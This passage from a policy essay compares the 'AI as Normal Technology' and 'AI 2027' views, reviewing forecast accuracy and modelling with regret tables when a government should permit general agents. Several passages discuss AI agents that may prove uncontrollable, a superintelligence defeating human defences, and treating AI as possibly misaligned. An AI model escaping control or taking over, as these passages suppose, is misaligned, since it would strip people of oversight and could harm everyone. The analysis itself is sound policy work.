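Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), they describe the response to computer worms that caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and installed fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Similarly, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not the customer used AI to plan an attack.

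The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delays its spread by only a few months, because downloadable models soon match the best private ones. A government that wanted more time would have to license models, restrict their publication and perhaps control where researchers may work. If someone then found a cheap way to train powerful models, these controls would suddenly fail, and society would be unprepared.

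They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Aguirre's compute caps would do the first two, but not the third if legislatures approved them.

The *AI 2027* team did not write its story as a recommendation and hoped the events would not happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were by November 2026 calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their own researchers.

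The value of a short delay depends on the forecast. A few months are a small part of a change that takes decades, but on the faster forecast they could be a third of the time between automated research and superintelligence. Resilience takes years to build, so it may come too late if the faster forecast is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build it as "uneven and largely untested".

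### Why the middle ground is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that splitting the difference and expecting superintelligence in about 2040 would not be a middle position, because the two groups disagree about causes as well as dates. Change will be fast whenever it starts if self-improving AI can overcome outside obstacles, and otherwise slow however capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two pictures can produce an inconsistent one, and say that if they are wrong they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

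This seems too strong. AI could overcome the obstacles in software, where companies can install a new program in a day, but not in medicine, where patient trials take years. Narayanan and Kapoor also say a reader can consistently accept their economic argument and reject their argument about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson takes roughly this position. He agrees that jobs will change slowly, but thinks AI's risks justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to change.

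The two groups found more to agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for Asterisk in November 2025. They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and both think the world would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years. Some of them had already spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

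### How the forecasts have fared

*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* agree about the next few years, so it is hard to use recent events to decide between them. If both give a result an 80 percent chance, seeing it happen is no reason to move towards either. Most of the forecasts that Todd (2026) checked in October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concern results of this kind.

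| Forecast | What was expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* on the annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
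| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers on AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on the share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Most forecasters on GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, so the scenario is one of the more accurate forecasts. That is some reason to trust it on how quickly AI improves, but its most important claims are about events that have not happened yet.

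The lack of a large effect on GDP or employment fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the *AI 2027* team also expected little effect before strong AGI. Forecasts of AI capabilities were accurate in some cases and too low in others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7, while its median forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low.

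METR's time horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), taking the best public models from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

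*AI 2027*'s forecast depends on such growth, but the growth comes mainly from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is much like choosing an experiment, so this is some evidence that AI still lacks research taste. Neither result is much evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, since they expect slow effects even when capabilities grow quickly.

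**Research speed at Anthropic.** A better test of *AI 2027* is whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

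Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and see a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all office work before 2028.

A year earlier, the AI 2027 forecasters had been moving their dates later. Between April and November 2025, three of them changed their median dates for strong AGI from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a government would be unwise to base policy on the most recent one. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept that one company has doubled its speed, since this doesn't show that AI can change hospitals or courts any faster.

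**ARC-AGI-3** is a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. People could solve all of its puzzle environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The rise shows that models can learn this kind of puzzle. It does not favour either group, because both had written a year earlier that AI might match people on the test by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that such scores show whether AI can do a job.

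The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. So expecting a slow timetable is a common view among forecasters. But the panel answered in April and May, before the breakthroughs in mathematics, and both groups have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. The dates also concern only AI's capabilities, so someone could accept 2050 and still expect AI to be uncontrollable when it reaches that level.

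**Forecasting itself.** Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that can be checked directly, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes another contest, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The prediction has held so far, but this trend puts it at risk.

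Officials mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how a ban on agents would change the chance of a disaster. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the things AI forecasters have not yet shown they can do well.

Both groups wrote that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks wrong. Less than a year after they made it, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though with some human direction.

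### An illustrative choice between tools and agents

A simple example with invented values shows which disagreements matter for policy. A government can permit only tools, here meaning systems that do not act on their own, or it can also permit general agents. Permitting only tools is worth 50 whatever happens. Permitting agents as well is worth 50 if AI progress stalls, 100 if the agents prove controllable and −200 if they do not.

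| | Progress stalls | Agents are controllable | Agents are uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of tools alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Value of general agents | 50 | 100 | −200 |
| Regret after choosing tools | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Regret after choosing agents | 0 | 0 | 250 |

Let *s*, *c* and *u* be the probabilities of the three cases, in the order of the columns. Expected value is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Agents have the higher expected value if

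50*s* + 100*c* − 200*u* > 50.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the 50 on the right equals 50*s* + 50*c* + 50*u*. Subtracting this from both sides leaves

50*c* − 250*u* > 0, or *c* > 5*u*.

Agents are the better bet only if controllable success is more than five times as likely as uncontrollable success. The probability of a stall does not affect which choice is better if that ratio stays the same. For example, both choices are worth 50 if the chances of a stall, controllable success and uncontrollable success are 40, 50 and 10 percent, and also if they are 70, 25 and 5 percent.

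In this example, the choice depends on how hard agents are to control. Whether progress will stall, the subject of many arguments about AI forecasts, makes no difference because agents are worth the same as tools if it does. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that control is fairly easy, while *AI 2027* argues that companies are not on track to achieve it, so the two could agree on every date and still support opposite choices.

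The factor of five depends on the invented values. If tools were worth 80 in every case and stalled agents were also worth 80, success would have to be 14 times as likely as disaster. If both were worth 20, the factor would be 2.75. Evidence about how much tools can do therefore matters as much as evidence about the danger of agents.

### Minimising regret

Nobody has good estimates of *c* and *u*. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such figures, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but no comparable records exist for superintelligence.

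One rule for choosing without probabilities is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is how much less a choice turns out to be worth than the best choice in the same case. If a government chooses tools, its largest possible regret is 50, which occurs if agents would have been controllable. If it chooses agents, its largest possible regret is 250, which occurs if they are not controllable, so the rule favours tools.

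The rule is useful when people have no idea which case is likely, but it does not use evidence about the odds when they have it. If the chance of control were 99 percent and the chance of disaster 1 percent, agents would have an expected value of 97, but the rule would still favor tools, at 50. It also gives great weight to the worst case on the list, so anyone who can add a bad enough case can decide the outcome.

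### When a rival builds agents anyway

So far, choosing tools has kept the government safe. Now suppose that in the uncontrollable case a rival builds agents anyway with probability *q*, and that the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone. In that case tools are worth

50(1 − *q*) − 200*q* = 50 − 250*q*,

while agents are still worth −200. Restraint therefore saves only 250(1 − *q*) instead of 250, and agents have the higher expected value if

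*c* > 5(1 − *q*)*u*.

If *q* is 0.9, the factor falls from 5 to 0.5. Building agents then has the higher expected value even if disaster is somewhat more likely than success, because holding back would probably not prevent the disaster. If two governments each think the other will probably build agents, both will build them, and both predictions will turn out to be correct.

The regret rule's result can also depend on how planners treat the rival's behaviour. If they average over what the rival might do, the largest regret from choosing agents is 250(1 − *q*), which is below 50 once *q* is above 0.8, and the rule then favours agents. If they treat a rival that holds back as a separate case, choosing agents can still lead to a regret of 250, so the rule favours tools.

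The calculation treats *q* as fixed, but governments can change it. An agreement that both sides could verify might lower *q* from 0.9 to 0.2 and raise the factor from 0.5 to 4. A model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning the race brings a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be sure it would benefit from racing. Confident forecasts of imminent superintelligence, which the *AI 2027* team offers as a reason to pause, could therefore also encourage a government to race.

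### Option value and the cost of delay

A government can also permit only tools while researchers find out whether agents are controllable, and then decide whether to permit agents. Erkers saw this option value in tool AI. If developers build agents first and the agents turn out to be uncontrollable, the government can no longer make that choice.

For simplicity, this example assumes that progress will not stall and that agents have an 80 percent chance of being controllable. Research will show whether they are, and the loss from waiting for the result is *d*.

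| Choice | Expected value with no rival | Expected value if *q* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| General agents now | 40 | 40 |
| Tools permanently | 50 | 5 |
| Tools now, then agents if they prove controllable | 90 − *d* | 45 − *d* |

With no rival, waiting is best as long as the harm from delay is less than 40, but that limit falls to 5 if a rival will probably go ahead. This harm includes cures arriving later, a drawback Aguirre conceded.

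Waiting is also worth less if the research is unreliable. If tests catch only half of the uncontrollable agents, and never reject a controllable one, the value of waiting without a rival falls from 90 − *d* to 65 − *d*. If researchers learn nothing, the government still loses *d* by waiting and is no better informed. METR's finding that AI abilities are becoming harder to measure therefore weakens the case for waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a pause, but they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a central aim of AI policy.

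### Policies that help across the forecasts

Planners in other fields have also had to choose policies when forecasts conflict. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites studies of flood defences and British support for nuclear power in which researchers looked for policies that would work in many possible futures, rather than the best policy for one forecast.

In the illustrative example, resilience is a policy of this kind. If better defences cost 5 and reduced the loss in a disaster from 200 to 100, they would be worth having whenever the chance of a disaster was above 5 percent. They would help whether the government's own companies or a rival built the agents. But they would make agents a more attractive gamble, since the factor of five would fall to three. They would also do little against the superintelligence of *AI 2027*, which might defeat any defence people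 had prepared.

The two groups' joint essay lists policies that both support. Developers would have to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems during and after training. The law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Governments would hire people who understand AI and watch for companies secretly using AI to make rapid progress. These measures would give people better information before they decide, which makes waiting more valuable. They would also be useful if AI remained a normal technology, because auditors can find ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones.

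Both groups also want to keep current AI from having autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They want developers to treat every AI as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. They think spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it. The list omits the policies they disagree about most, including a pause and limits on publishing models.

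The shared policies have not been adopted despite this agreement. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have yet to see the US federal government take concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research. They suspect that politicians find restrictions on AI companies tempting because a president can impose them alone, while resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.
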